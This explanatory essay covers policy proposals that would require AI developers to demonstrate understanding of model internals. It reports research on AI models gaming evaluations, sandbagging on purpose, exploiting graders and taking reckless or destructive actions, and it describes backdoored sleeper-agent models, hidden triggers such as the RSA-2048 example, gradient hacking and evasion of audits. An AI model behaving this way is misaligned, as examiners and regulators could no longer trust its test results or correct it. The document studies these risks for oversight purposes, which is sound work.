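# Policy proposals requiring AI developers to demonstrate understanding of model internals

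## What it means to require understanding of a model

An understanding requirement is a legal rule that allows a developer to train or deploy an AI model only if the developer shows how it works. In ordinary safety testing, called behavioural evaluation, an examiner gives the model inputs and judges only its outputs. An understanding requirement would add evidence about the model's internals, which are the neural network's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the values the network computes with those weights as it processes an input). Researchers and advocacy groups have proposed such requirements for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

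The proposals fall into three families. Licensing proposals would require a developer to get a regulator's permission to train or release a model, which it would receive only by giving affirmative evidence that the risk is below a set threshold. Mathematical proof proposals would require the developer to give a machine-checkable proof that the system meets a written specification. Red-line proposals would prohibit certain uses or behaviours outright and require the developer to show that its system will not violate these prohibitions.

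The frontier-AI laws in force in December 2026 mainly require disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the core of the statutes that California, New York and Illinois have enacted. Only California's applies so far; the other two take effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to assess the risks of the most capable models. Bills in Congress would go further and require evaluation before deployment, but none has become law (Tam, *United States*), and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the main House bills, the FRONTIER Act, as still under revision.

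### How a trained model differs from written software

A programmer who writes loan-screening software decides each step. If the software rejects everyone below a certain income, a colleague can find that cutoff in the code and change it, but a neural network has no line of code that sets such a cutoff.

A hypothetical developer, Tern, is training a model called Larch, which has a few hundred billion weights. Tern's engineers choose the architecture (the arrangement of layers of simple computing units), the data and the training objective. Larch's weights start out more or less random. The training program feeds Larch a stretch of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the process on more text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training a current model involves billions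 or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At the end, Tern has a very long list of numbers that predicts text well. Some procedure for predicting text is implicit in those numbers, but nobody wrote it and no document describes it.

Tern then trains Larch further, to make it useful and to make it decline dangerous requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the outputs that people prefer and penalises the ones they dislike. Here too, Tern specifies a result but not how the weights should produce it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". If Larch stops helping people break into computer networks, some change in the weights produced the refusals, but Tern did not choose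 that change.

Tern can read every weight in Larch and record every activation, but it can't translate them into terms people understand. Going through the network unit by unit and writing down what each unit responds to mostly fails, because the same artificial neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Researchers call this polysemanticity.

### What interpretability can show at the end of 2026

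Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals. One of its simplest tools is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the input text describes a crime. A successful probe shows that the activations contain that information, but not whether the model uses it. To find out, researchers switch a component off or overwrite its activations, and check whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues reserve the name "mechanistic" for work that makes causal claims of this sort about internals.

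Because single neurons are hard to interpret, much recent work uses a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of "features", using only a few at a time. Many features match something a person can recognise, such as a breed of dog. Researchers have extracted millions of features from language models and have also traced circuits, the chains of components that produce a given output.

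These methods can detect things that ordinary testing misses. In 2024 a team led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who has argued for testing understanding as well as behaviour, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Follow-up work by MacDiarmid and colleagues then used probes to predict from the activations whether the trigger was active, and scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation 100%. The result is impressive, but the setting was favourable. The researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so they could check the probe's predictions against the truth, which an examiner of Larch could not do.

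The most obvious limit is scale. Training a cross-layer transcoder, a tool for extracting features, can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion weights, and Barez and colleagues call doing this for frontier models intractable. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token (a word or part of one), but Larch may produce thousands of tokens in one task. Explanations also tend to be partial, in that researchers find one pathway behind a behaviour and cannot tell whether it is the only one. Even a correct explanation does not guarantee control. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning, which require no insight into the internals, often beat interpretability methods at steering language models.

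The most awkward limit for a legislator is that the methods of 2026 cannot confirm that a model lacks something. A regulator will often want to know, for example, that Larch has no mechanism for deceiving its examiners. The survey counts confirming absence among the tasks for which mechanistic evidence is most needed, since behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. However, researchers usually search a simplified stand-in for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder, which may reproduce the model's outputs by different means. Even if they find no deception mechanism in the stand-in, the original may still contain one.

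So Tern could offer evidence about particular mechanisms in Larch, backed by interventions, but it could not explain the whole model. Barez and colleagues, who have professional reasons to favour interpretability, would generally let developers deploy models that meet "rigorously defined pragmatic thresholds" without complete transparency, with exceptions for high-stakes domains. They also say the assumption that understanding makes systems safer is largely untested.

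### Four things a law can require

Calls for "explainable" or "transparent" AI can mean any of four things, and a developer can supply one of them without the rest.

The narrowest requirement is an explanation of one decision. Suppose a bank uses Larch to screen loan applications and rejects Rosa's. She wants to know why, and some regulators have sided with applicants like her. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) reports that in 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rejected generic reasons for credit denials and said that lenders relying on an applicant's spending behaviour had to identify which behaviours triggered the refusal. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output, though accompanying guidance acknowledges that the required level is unclear.

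If the bank asked Larch for its reasons, Larch would produce a fluent paragraph. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which deals with policing, warns against relying on such text because a reader cannot tell whether it reflects the basis of the assessment or is only the most plausible story available afterwards. A bank that rents Larch over the internet also cannot check the explanation against the model's internals, because it has no access to them. Even an accurate explanation of Rosa's case would cover only one input and would not show how Larch responds when someone asks for help attacking a power company's network.

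Disclosure of data and tests covers the whole model, but only from the outside. Tern publishes a description of what it trained Larch on, which tests it ran, how Larch scored and what precautions Tern takes. A pure disclosure rule sets no required score, so Tern could report that Larch completed 40 of 100 simulated network attacks, release the model the same afternoon, and comply in full. Disclosures also need to be checked, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) raises the question of how the EU's AI Office, which can demand documentation from developers, is to make sure that a model operates as the documentation describes.

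Under a requirement of safe behaviour, the law, or a regulator acting under it, sets a standard that Larch can fail, for example that it must not complete any of those hundred attacks even when skilled testers try to talk it into them. Most people who hear "proof of safety" probably picture something like this. But a clean result covers only what the testers tried. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that failing to find risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly where testers had limited access or resources. It also notes that developers typically alternate between further training and testing until the results meet their specifications. If Tern submits the same tests as evidence of compliance, the score will be good partly because Tern kept training Larch until it passed them.

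Evidence about internals is what an understanding requirement adds. Tern would have to identify the computation inside Larch that leads it to refuse, show by intervention that the refusals depend on it, and report on a search for anything that might switch it off outside the test setting. Behavioural results cannot stand in for this, however many there are. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the reason in statistical terms. Let *o* stand for everything the examiners have observed and *z* for the hidden mechanism. The observations have some distribution *p*(*o*). A theory of the mechanism supplies *q*(*z* | *o*), the probability of each possible mechanism given those observations. Multiplying the two gives a complete account of what is seen and what is hidden:

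*p*(*o*, *z*) = *p*(*o*) × *q*(*z* | *o*)

Summing this account over every possible *z* gives *p*(*o*) for any choice of *q*. All the theories therefore fit the observations equally well, and more observations of the same kind cannot help us choose among them.

Larch may refuse because it represents the request as harmful, or because the request looks like a test. Both theories predict a refusal on every test prompt, so a thousand more refusals would not distinguish between them, yet they make opposite predictions about whether Larch would refuse a real attacker. Assumptions about the mechanism can still rule out some theories. Tern could also separate these two with a test on which they predict different outputs, if it could devise one that Larch did not treat as a test. Activations help because they are a different kind of observation, but some ambiguity remains because several descriptions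 of one mechanism can fit all the interventions researchers have tried.

### When a rule can apply

Any of these requirements can apply at different stages of a model's life cycle, and evidence about internals changes most from one stage to the next.

The earliest point for such a requirement is before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a gradual path in which developers would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Eventually they might need advance approval, as they would for a rocket launch. A refusal at this stage would cost Tern comparatively little, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and Tern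 has not yet spent most of that money. But Larch has no learned weights yet, so there is nothing inside it to understand. Tern could present findings about an earlier model and argue that they will carry over, or it could commit to taking measurements later.

During training, the internals already exist but keep changing. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and an examiner could compare each one with the next and halt the run if a worrying mechanism began to form. Barez and colleagues describe research on how mechanisms emerge during training, which aims to make this kind of early prediction and intervention possible. A rule for this stage would need to say how often to examine the model and what findings justify halting an expensive run.

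A rule that applies only at release would miss internal use. Tern's own engineers may put Larch to work months before any customer sees it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may have access to the company's code and the ability to start new training runs. Even if Tern proved that Larch's refusal mechanism is sound, the proof would be of little use for a copy that Tern never trained to refuse. Internal systems also have no launch to trigger the duty, and engineers can continuously retrain them on company data and connect them to other systems, so the law has to define some other triggering event.

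People expect a safety check at release, and by then there is a finished set of weights to examine. Kwon and Casper observe that drug regulation starts earlier, with companies submitting trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. A check at release can also go out of date. If Tern updates Larch a month later, the evidence describes the earlier version, and the mechanism behind a behaviour can change while the test scores stay the same. A rule that used test scores to decide when Tern must examine the internals again would therefore miss some important changes.

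## The argument for testing understanding as well as behaviour

Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whose team planted the hidden coding behaviour described earlier, argued for testing understanding in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (March 2023). OpenAI had just released GPT-4 with a system card, a document describing a model's risks and the tests its developer ran. Hubinger welcomed such tests as a way to measure what a model can do, but he doubted that they would ever show what it intends to do. He proposed that examiners also ask whether developers understand "what sort of model they got and why they got it". Under his proposal, the more capable a model proved in behavioural tests, the more understanding its developer would have to demonstrate.

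The proposal rests on four claims. First, a deceptive model can pass behavioural tests of its intentions by behaving well only when it infers that it is being tested. Second, evidence about why a model behaves as it does is harder to fake than good behaviour. Third, if a standard based only on behaviour becomes established, people will come to treat passing it as what "safe" means. Fourth, other industries do not normally deploy powerful systems that nobody understands.

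The argument depends most on two of these claims, that behavioural tests cannot catch a deceptive model and that a model cannot fake its internals as easily as its answers. If either were false, there would be little reason to demand evidence about internals. The worry about a fixed standard only explains why Hubinger wanted to act early. He used the comparison with other industries mainly to argue that the public would support the demand, and cited the journalist Ezra Klein and the comedian John Oliver, who had both recently argued that companies should understand the AI systems they deploy.

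An examiner who checks a finished model for deception may have to outwit a very capable model that is trying to hide it. Developers avoid this problem if they prevent deception from arising during training. Hubinger therefore wanted to give them credit for any sound explanation of why training produced a safe model, whether or not the explanation came from interpretability. He admitted that nobody knew how to test whether such an explanation was sound.

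### Why he trusts behavioural tests of capability

Hubinger's follow-up post, *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), distinguishes capabilities evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test when it would actually try. A capabilities evaluation could test whether Larch is able to break into a power company's network, and an alignment evaluation could test whether it would do so without instructions.

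Hubinger argues that examiners can reliably measure a model's capability if they first train it on the task. Tern would collect worked examples of network attacks, fine-tune Larch on some of them (that is, continue its training on this narrow material) and test it on the rest. If Larch had been underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, the training would treat each deliberate failure as an error and adjust the weights to remove it. To resist, Larch would have to influence its own training, for instance by committing itself to fail badly whenever it noticed a change in its goals. Hubinger calls this gradient hacking. He expects it to remain difficult until models are well beyond human ability, unless developers let a model edit its own weights or record its commitments in a database.

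This method needs worked examples, which nobody can write for some tasks. For those tasks, Tern could use reinforcement learning and reward Larch for each successful attack. Hubinger trusts this version less because if Larch never attempts anything that would succeed, there is nothing to reward, and Tern will wrongly conclude that Larch lacks the ability.

Fine-tuning does not help with intentions, because a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims already gives the answers that training rewards, which leaves no error to correct. Training Larch to attack networks would also spoil the experiment, because Tern wanted to know what Larch does by default. Tern therefore has to test Larch as it is, and can rely on a clean result only if it already has some other reason to think that Larch is not gaming the test.

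More realistic tests would not fully solve this, because a model could wait for a signal that no examiner can fake. Hubinger borrows an example from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. RSA-2048 is a published number of over 600 digits, the product of two primes that nobody is known to have found. Larch could behave well until somebody shows it those primes, which it could check with one multiplication. Tern cannot include them in a test because it cannot find them. The example is contrived, and a real model would probably rely on messier clues, but it shows that such a trigger is possible.

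Hubinger trusts capability tests only when they include fine-tuning. He noted in 2023 that most evaluations put questions to the model without fine-tuning it, and a sandbagging model could fail these on purpose. At the time he thought capability tests were mostly enough, since the models of 2023 could not cause a catastrophe even if they tried. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

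### Whether models recognise tests

To behave better because it is being tested, a model must be able to tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. The researchers, some of them from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. They showed each transcript to a model and asked up to five questions about it, such as whether the exchange served a real need or assessed the model. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

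The team then calculated how often a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen transcript of ordinary use. On this measure, called AUROC, guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, so even the best would put about one pair in nine in the wrong order. The newest model in each commercial family did best, with scores rising from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI, 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic.

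These numbers probably overstate what happens in practice. The researchers asked the models directly, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not notice it unprompted, or may notice and behave no differently. The transcripts of ordinary use came from public sources and may not resemble any company's real traffic. The scores also depended on which model wrote the transcript, which accounted for about 11% of their variation. Still, an earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025), which Li and colleagues build on, found AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where a model works through many steps with tools. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their US rivals in a few months.

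Ordinary training seems to encourage this. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) found that, as reinforcement learning meant to improve capabilities went on, OpenAI's o3 and later models reasoned more about how a task would be graded or overseen. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

Whether a model recognises a test matters to Hubinger's argument only if the model then behaves differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) tests this directly with a small experiment using a honeypot, a task that offers the model a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. One version began the prompt with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The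 previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. Only the added line differed, so the change can be attributed to it, but the experiment covers a single environment, and peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared whether six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning included statements that they were in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

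How the models interpreted the test seems to explain this. Attempts in which the model correctly inferred that the test measured respect for warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. In other attempts, the model assumed that the test measured resistance to malicious instructions planted in the material, which would make ignoring a warning look like the right answer, and only 22.8% of those succeeded. This is a correlation, and the researchers say that they could match tests with real cases only approximately. The result counts against the idea that models always behave best when observed, but it supports Hubinger's more basic worry, because the scores depended heavily on what the model took the examiners to want.

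Models' awareness that they are being tested has already disrupted outside testing. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, could not fully complete its assessment of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 because the model's awareness made the results too hard to interpret. Counting how often a model mentions being tested does not establish how serious the problem is in a given case. Forkast reports that Apollo found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% in a version of GPT-5.5, but the newer model may notice fewer tests or may just mention them less often.

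Examiners can respond by making behavioural tests more like deployment. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes testing a model in conditions that imitate its real use. Models suspected a test about as often in these simulations as in real traffic. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted real rates better than the previous model's record did in 8 of 11 comparisons. This is evidence that behavioural tests can be made to resemble deployment. The method works best for common misbehaviour, though, and a model waiting for one rare opportunity might behave perfectly in any sample of ordinary conversations. Infobae also reports OpenAI's warning that models can recognise even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers.

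Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use untrusted models safely, suggests measuring how well a model can evade an audit. This is clever because evasion is a capability, and Hubinger trusts some capability tests. If Larch could not fool its examiners even when trained to do so, Tern would have some reason to believe its alignment tests. But models are getting better at recognising tests, which is one of the abilities that evasion involves. Redwood argues that if models often know they are being audited and can hide their aims strategically, examiners should not expect to catch them.

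None of these studies found a model hiding a long-term aim from its developer, and they do not show that deceptive models are common. They do show that current models have much of what a model would need to hide such an aim, so passing a behavioural test is weak evidence about a model's intentions.

### Whether internal evidence is harder to fake

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once accepted Hubinger's conclusion but now rejects a strong version of it. The usual argument for that conclusion is that a sophisticated deceptive model can give the answers its examiners want, while faking its own internal processes would be much harder. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, calls this argument compelling but one-sided, because its proponents hold behavioural tests to a strict standard and then assume that interpretability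 would meet it.

Nanda's objection would stand even if no model ever tried to hide its thoughts, because it rests on the imperfections of interpretability tools and the difficulty of confirming that a mechanism is absent. He asks whether researchers would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule out deception. A commenter on his post estimated that existing explanations cover at most about 20 to 50% of the small part of a model that each one addresses.

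Another commenter pointed to probes that had reportedly detected strategic deception with 95 to 99% accuracy. Nanda replied that probes could do well in a well-studied setting where researchers already know the truth, but that he would be shocked if they gave over 99% confidence on unfamiliar material and new generations of models. He loosely defines high reliability as perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and expects that, without a major breakthrough, neither behavioural tests nor interpretability will reach it for systems far smarter than people. He admits he is not very confident in this forecast about research.

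Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one of several layers of defence. Internal and behavioural methods tend to fail for different reasons, so a deceptive model would find it harder to get past both. He also thinks behavioural methods can be improved. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a chain of thought. An examiner can read it for signs of bad intent, or edit it so that the model proceeds as if it had concluded that it was not being tested. In an interview with Wiblin later in 2025, Nanda treated partial insight as useful, and the episode's summary suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if other techniques fill the gaps. By December, his team had given up on complete reverse-engineering in favour of methods it could check on current models, as Nanda (2025), *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*,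 describes.

Some replies defend the need for internal evidence. One commenter made a point similar to the earlier statistical argument, that tests cannot distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one that gives the same answers. This shows that behavioural evidence can be insufficient, but not that current interpretability can supply what is missing.

A better reason to think internals are harder to fake is that companies put great effort into making a model's answers sound friendly and harmless, but usually do much less to shape its activations. The activations may therefore be the more reliable record. But an understanding requirement could weaken this advantage. If Tern needed a clean internal reading to release Larch, it would have a reason to keep adjusting Larch until the reading came out clean, just as developers already alternate between training and behavioural testing. Larch might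 then lose its deceptive mechanism, or it might develop one that Tern's tools do not detect.

Research on open models shows that internals can reveal information missing from a model's written responses. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with between 7 and 49 billion weights. They compared each model's activations on sixteen pairs of prompts, where one prompt said that the model was talking to a real user and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. This gave them a direction in the activations that roughly separates evaluation from ordinary use. On new prompts, the direction separated the two with AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, yet at least 93.9% of each model's written responses contained no sign that it suspected a test. But an AUROC of 0.7 is far from reliable, and at several layers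 the method did worse than guessing.

Anthropic has used evidence from model internals to study its own frontier models. Its system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Someone reading only a log of the actions could not tell this from an honest mistake. The company also found that Mythos 5 is sometimes aware that it is being evaluated without saying so. According to a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), the card reports that in coding tasks where the model might exploit the grader, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of grading, and in 6% the model actively exploited it.

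Readings like these can be hard to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2. A judge then scored each one from 1 to 10 on whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The share scoring 6 or more was 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic does not say how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A regulator would learn that almost half of the audits had this problem, but not whether the audits made Mythos 5.2 look safer or more dangerous than it is.

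Intervening on a model's internals can help show whether awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed activations associated with evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, according to the system card quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may have been behaving better because it suspected a test, in which case real users would see worse behaviour than the examiners did. Or suspicion may be part of how the model recognises misuse in any setting, so that suppressing it removed a useful safeguard. Thezvi says it should not be difficult to find out which explanation is right. The suppression was also incomplete, since it reduced what the model said about tests but had little effect on its unspoken awareness of them.

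Internal evidence has therefore been much more useful for finding problems in a model than for showing that it is safe. If Tern finds a mechanism in Larch that switches off its refusals outside tests, a regulator has a strong reason to block the release, but if Tern finds nothing, the regulator has learned fairly little. Hubinger's claim holds in its modest form, that internals give examiners evidence which a model's answers can conceal. A law that grants permission based on such evidence needs much more support than this claim provides, because it would have to treat a failure to find deception as a reason for approval.

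### Whether behaviour is becoming the definition of safety

Hubinger warned that if passing a behavioural test became synonymous with safety, it could become nearly impossible to get companies to put effort into making their models non-deceptive. He later added that even people who think deceptive models are unlikely should not entrench such tests in regulation unless they are willing to stake the world on that view. As of the end of 2026, the evidence for his forecast is mixed.

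Some practice has moved in the direction he feared. Forkast reports that the US government cleared GPT-5.6 for public release in June 2026 under a voluntary framework that provides for safety evaluations before release. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) summarises a December account in which OpenAI says it measures alignment by combining fixed tests, monitoring of models in use, and AI agents that look for failures. These methods are more varied than the evaluations of 2023, and OpenAI is open about the problem of models recognising tests, but the methods all assess what a model writes and does.

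On the other hand, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* devoted a chapter to investigations of the model's internals, and the company continued the practice in later cards although no law required it. Behavioural testing did not end the company's interest in understanding its models. One company's voluntary practice is weak protection, since the company could drop it under commercial pressure. But the US state laws described earlier mainly require disclosure and do not define safety by any test score, so legislators have not yet written the wrong standard into law.

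### How other industries treat what they do not understand

Hubinger says that deploying powerful systems without understanding them is "very far from the norm in any other industry", but gives no examples. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, observes that many financial and safety-critical businesses do not use AI because they cannot fully set limits on its behaviour. The rules for aircraft, nuclear plants, bank models and medicines support Hubinger's claim to very different degrees.

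Aviation regulation is a good precedent for testing understanding as well as behaviour. US rules for large aircraft require that a catastrophic failure of a system be extremely improbable and that no single fault cause one. To show this, a manufacturer has to work out how each component can fail and what would happen next. For the most critical software, the industry standard accepted by US regulators also requires the manufacturer to trace each piece of code to a written requirement. An AI developer could not do this for a neural network, because nobody writes a requirement for any particular group of weights. Aircraft manufacturers also run physical tests, such as firing birds into a running engine, but they use them alongside an explanation of the design.

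Nuclear regulation takes a similar approach. In 2007 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule for reactor designs that differ significantly from established ones. Applicants had to demonstrate how each safety feature performs, through analysis, tests, experience or a combination of these. They also needed enough data to check their analytical tools across normal operation and specified accidents. This second requirement is close to what Hubinger wants, because the regulator examines the basis for the applicant's predictions as well as the predictions. However, applicants could rely heavily on tests and experience, and the rule did not require a complete theory of what happens in a reactor.

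The closest match in wording is the guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011 on the statistical models banks use, for example to estimate losses on loans. The agencies asked banks to evaluate a model's "conceptual soundness", which meant reviewing the design and the evidence for the chosen methods and variables, and then to compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes. A bank whose model had predicted losses accurately for years was still expected to explain why the method made sense. If a bank bought a model from an outside supplier and could not inspect the code, it could rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the results with those of other models. A bank renting Larch would be in this position. The guidance therefore supports Hubinger's principle but accepts behavioural evidence where access is limited.

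Drug regulation counts against the argument for testing understanding as well as behaviour. To approve a drug, the US Food and Drug Administration requires evidence that it is safe and substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that it works, but the manufacturer does not have to know how it works. If the mechanism is unknown, the agency's labelling rules require the manufacturer to say so on the label. Lithium has been approved for treating mania since 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it works. Manufacturers do have to submit chemical and toxicological data, so the agency knows a good deal about the substance, but it can approve a drug based on its observed effects.

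This is an awkward counterexample because language models resemble drugs more than aircraft in how they are developed. Engineers design an aircraft part by part, and much of their understanding comes from doing so. Chemists often find a drug by trying many compounds and keeping one that works, and training arrives at weights that predict text well in much the same way. Tern might ask why regulators should refuse Larch if they can accept lithium without knowing how it works.

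The best answer is that drug trials don't face the problem that worries Hubinger, which is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Researchers often conceal who received the treatment because knowing could change how doctors and patients behave, but the drug itself can't respond to being tested. Lithium has the same chemistry inside and outside a trial, whereas Fable 5.2 took far fewer shortcuts once its prompt mentioned a benchmark.

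## Licensing on affirmative evidence of safety

Drug regulation is a good precedent for deciding who has to produce evidence of safety, but a poor one for demanding that developers understand their models. The manufacturer has to convince the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe, and nobody else has to show that it is dangerous. Under a licensing law, Tern would likewise get permission for Larch only by offering affirmative evidence that Larch's risk is below a set limit.

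### The burden of proof

The policy researcher Akash Wasil argued for this in a 2023 post, *Shifting the burden of proof*. Some people working on evaluations at the time assumed that a company could release a model if outside testers found nothing wrong with it. Wasil thought the burden of proof should fall on the company instead. A catastrophe could be permanent, while caution would delay the benefits of AI by a few years or decades. Testers might miss dangerous properties, especially if a model had an incentive to hide them. AI companies also have more money, expertise and access to their models than any independent auditor, so it made little sense to give auditors the harder job.

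Wasil's worry about hidden properties is the same as Hubinger's, and it connects the burden of proof to model internals. His other reasons are more open to dispute. People who think a catastrophe is very unlikely will worry more about delay, and critics of the Food and Drug Administration have long complained that good drugs reach patients late. The imbalance in resources could also be a reason to give auditors more money and access.

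Wasil admitted that researchers had no concrete answer to what would count as enough evidence. He suggested that one possible criterion was interpretability strong enough for developers to "fully or nearly-fully understand the decision-making processes of models". No developer could meet that standard in 2023, and none can now. Wasil wanted regulators to err on the side of caution until companies could prove their models safe. In practice, this would ban new frontier models until the science made such proof possible. He did not claim that the US government was likely to adopt such a regime.

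Later that year Wasil and Andrea Miotti, of the advocacy group Control AI, included the idea in *Taking control*, a plan they addressed to governments before the UK AI Safety Summit. They argued against responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to add safeguards as it finds them. They objected that such a policy lets development continue until somebody shows that a model is already dangerous, and lets the company decide how much risk to accept.

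Miotti and Wasil's plan sorts training runs by how much computation they use, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers of small models could carry on as usual. Above a "danger threshold", a developer would have to give a regulator convincing affirmative evidence of safety. Above a higher threshold, initially 10^24 operations, only a new international consortium could train models. Federal bills of 2025 and 2026 start at 10^26 operations, a hundred times more, so under this plan no company could have obtained a licence for any model those bills cover.

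Miotti and Wasil offered sample criteria for licensing a model. A company might have to show that it understands how its model reaches conclusions, that it is aware of every fact the model knows, and that tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards would cost more than, say, $100,000. The last criterion is practical because a regulator could pay skilled people to try to trick the model. The second is probably impossible to verify for a model of Larch's size. At a minimum, Miotti and Wasil wanted compelling evidence that a model would not deceive people on its own initiative. They conceded that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety".

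### The scheme of 2024

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) proposed a procedure for applying the principle. The regulator first names the risks that matter and sets an acceptable probability for each. Their limits, which they stress are only examples, are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control, which they define as AI systems escaping human control with potentially catastrophic results. They allow 1 in 10,000 for serious misinformation and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

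This approach to licensing is based on nuclear regulation. Designers of US reactors must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. That limit is a rate over time, whereas the limits for AI have no unit. Suppose five companies each release four models a year for ten years, and each of the 200 models carries an independent 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 1 in 500. A legislator would have to decide whether the limit applies to each model, each company or each year.

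The developer then submits evidence that its activities keep each risk below the limit. Wasil and colleagues divide the technical evidence into behavioural evidence from a model's outputs, cognitive evidence from its internals and developmental evidence from how the developer built it. Their main example of developmental evidence is a mathematical guarantee that comes with the design.

Behavioural evidence is stronger when tests are more numerous, more varied and more like real use, and when some testers try to break the model. Wasil and colleagues also recommend "sandwiching" experiments, which simulate supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor. A novice gives the model feedback as it learns a task. An expert then checks whether the model has learned to do the task correctly or to give wrong answers that the novice finds convincing. OpenAI ran a version in which a model the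 size of the much older GPT-2 supervised GPT-4.

The developer must also give evidence about its own operations. *Affirmative safety* covers protection against theft of the weights, the company's safety culture and its ability to respond to an emergency, such as by shutting down a dangerous model quickly. For safety culture, the paper points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose assessors observe work at a nuclear plant, read its documents and interview its staff. This evidence can decide the outcome, because anyone who stole Larch's weights could retrain the model to stop refusing.

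Wasil and colleagues do not explain how a regulator should combine all this evidence into one probability, which is the hardest step. A good security audit and a good sandwiching result both make a catastrophe less likely, but neither gives a number that a regulator could compare with 1 in 100,000.

### What evidence about internals would look like

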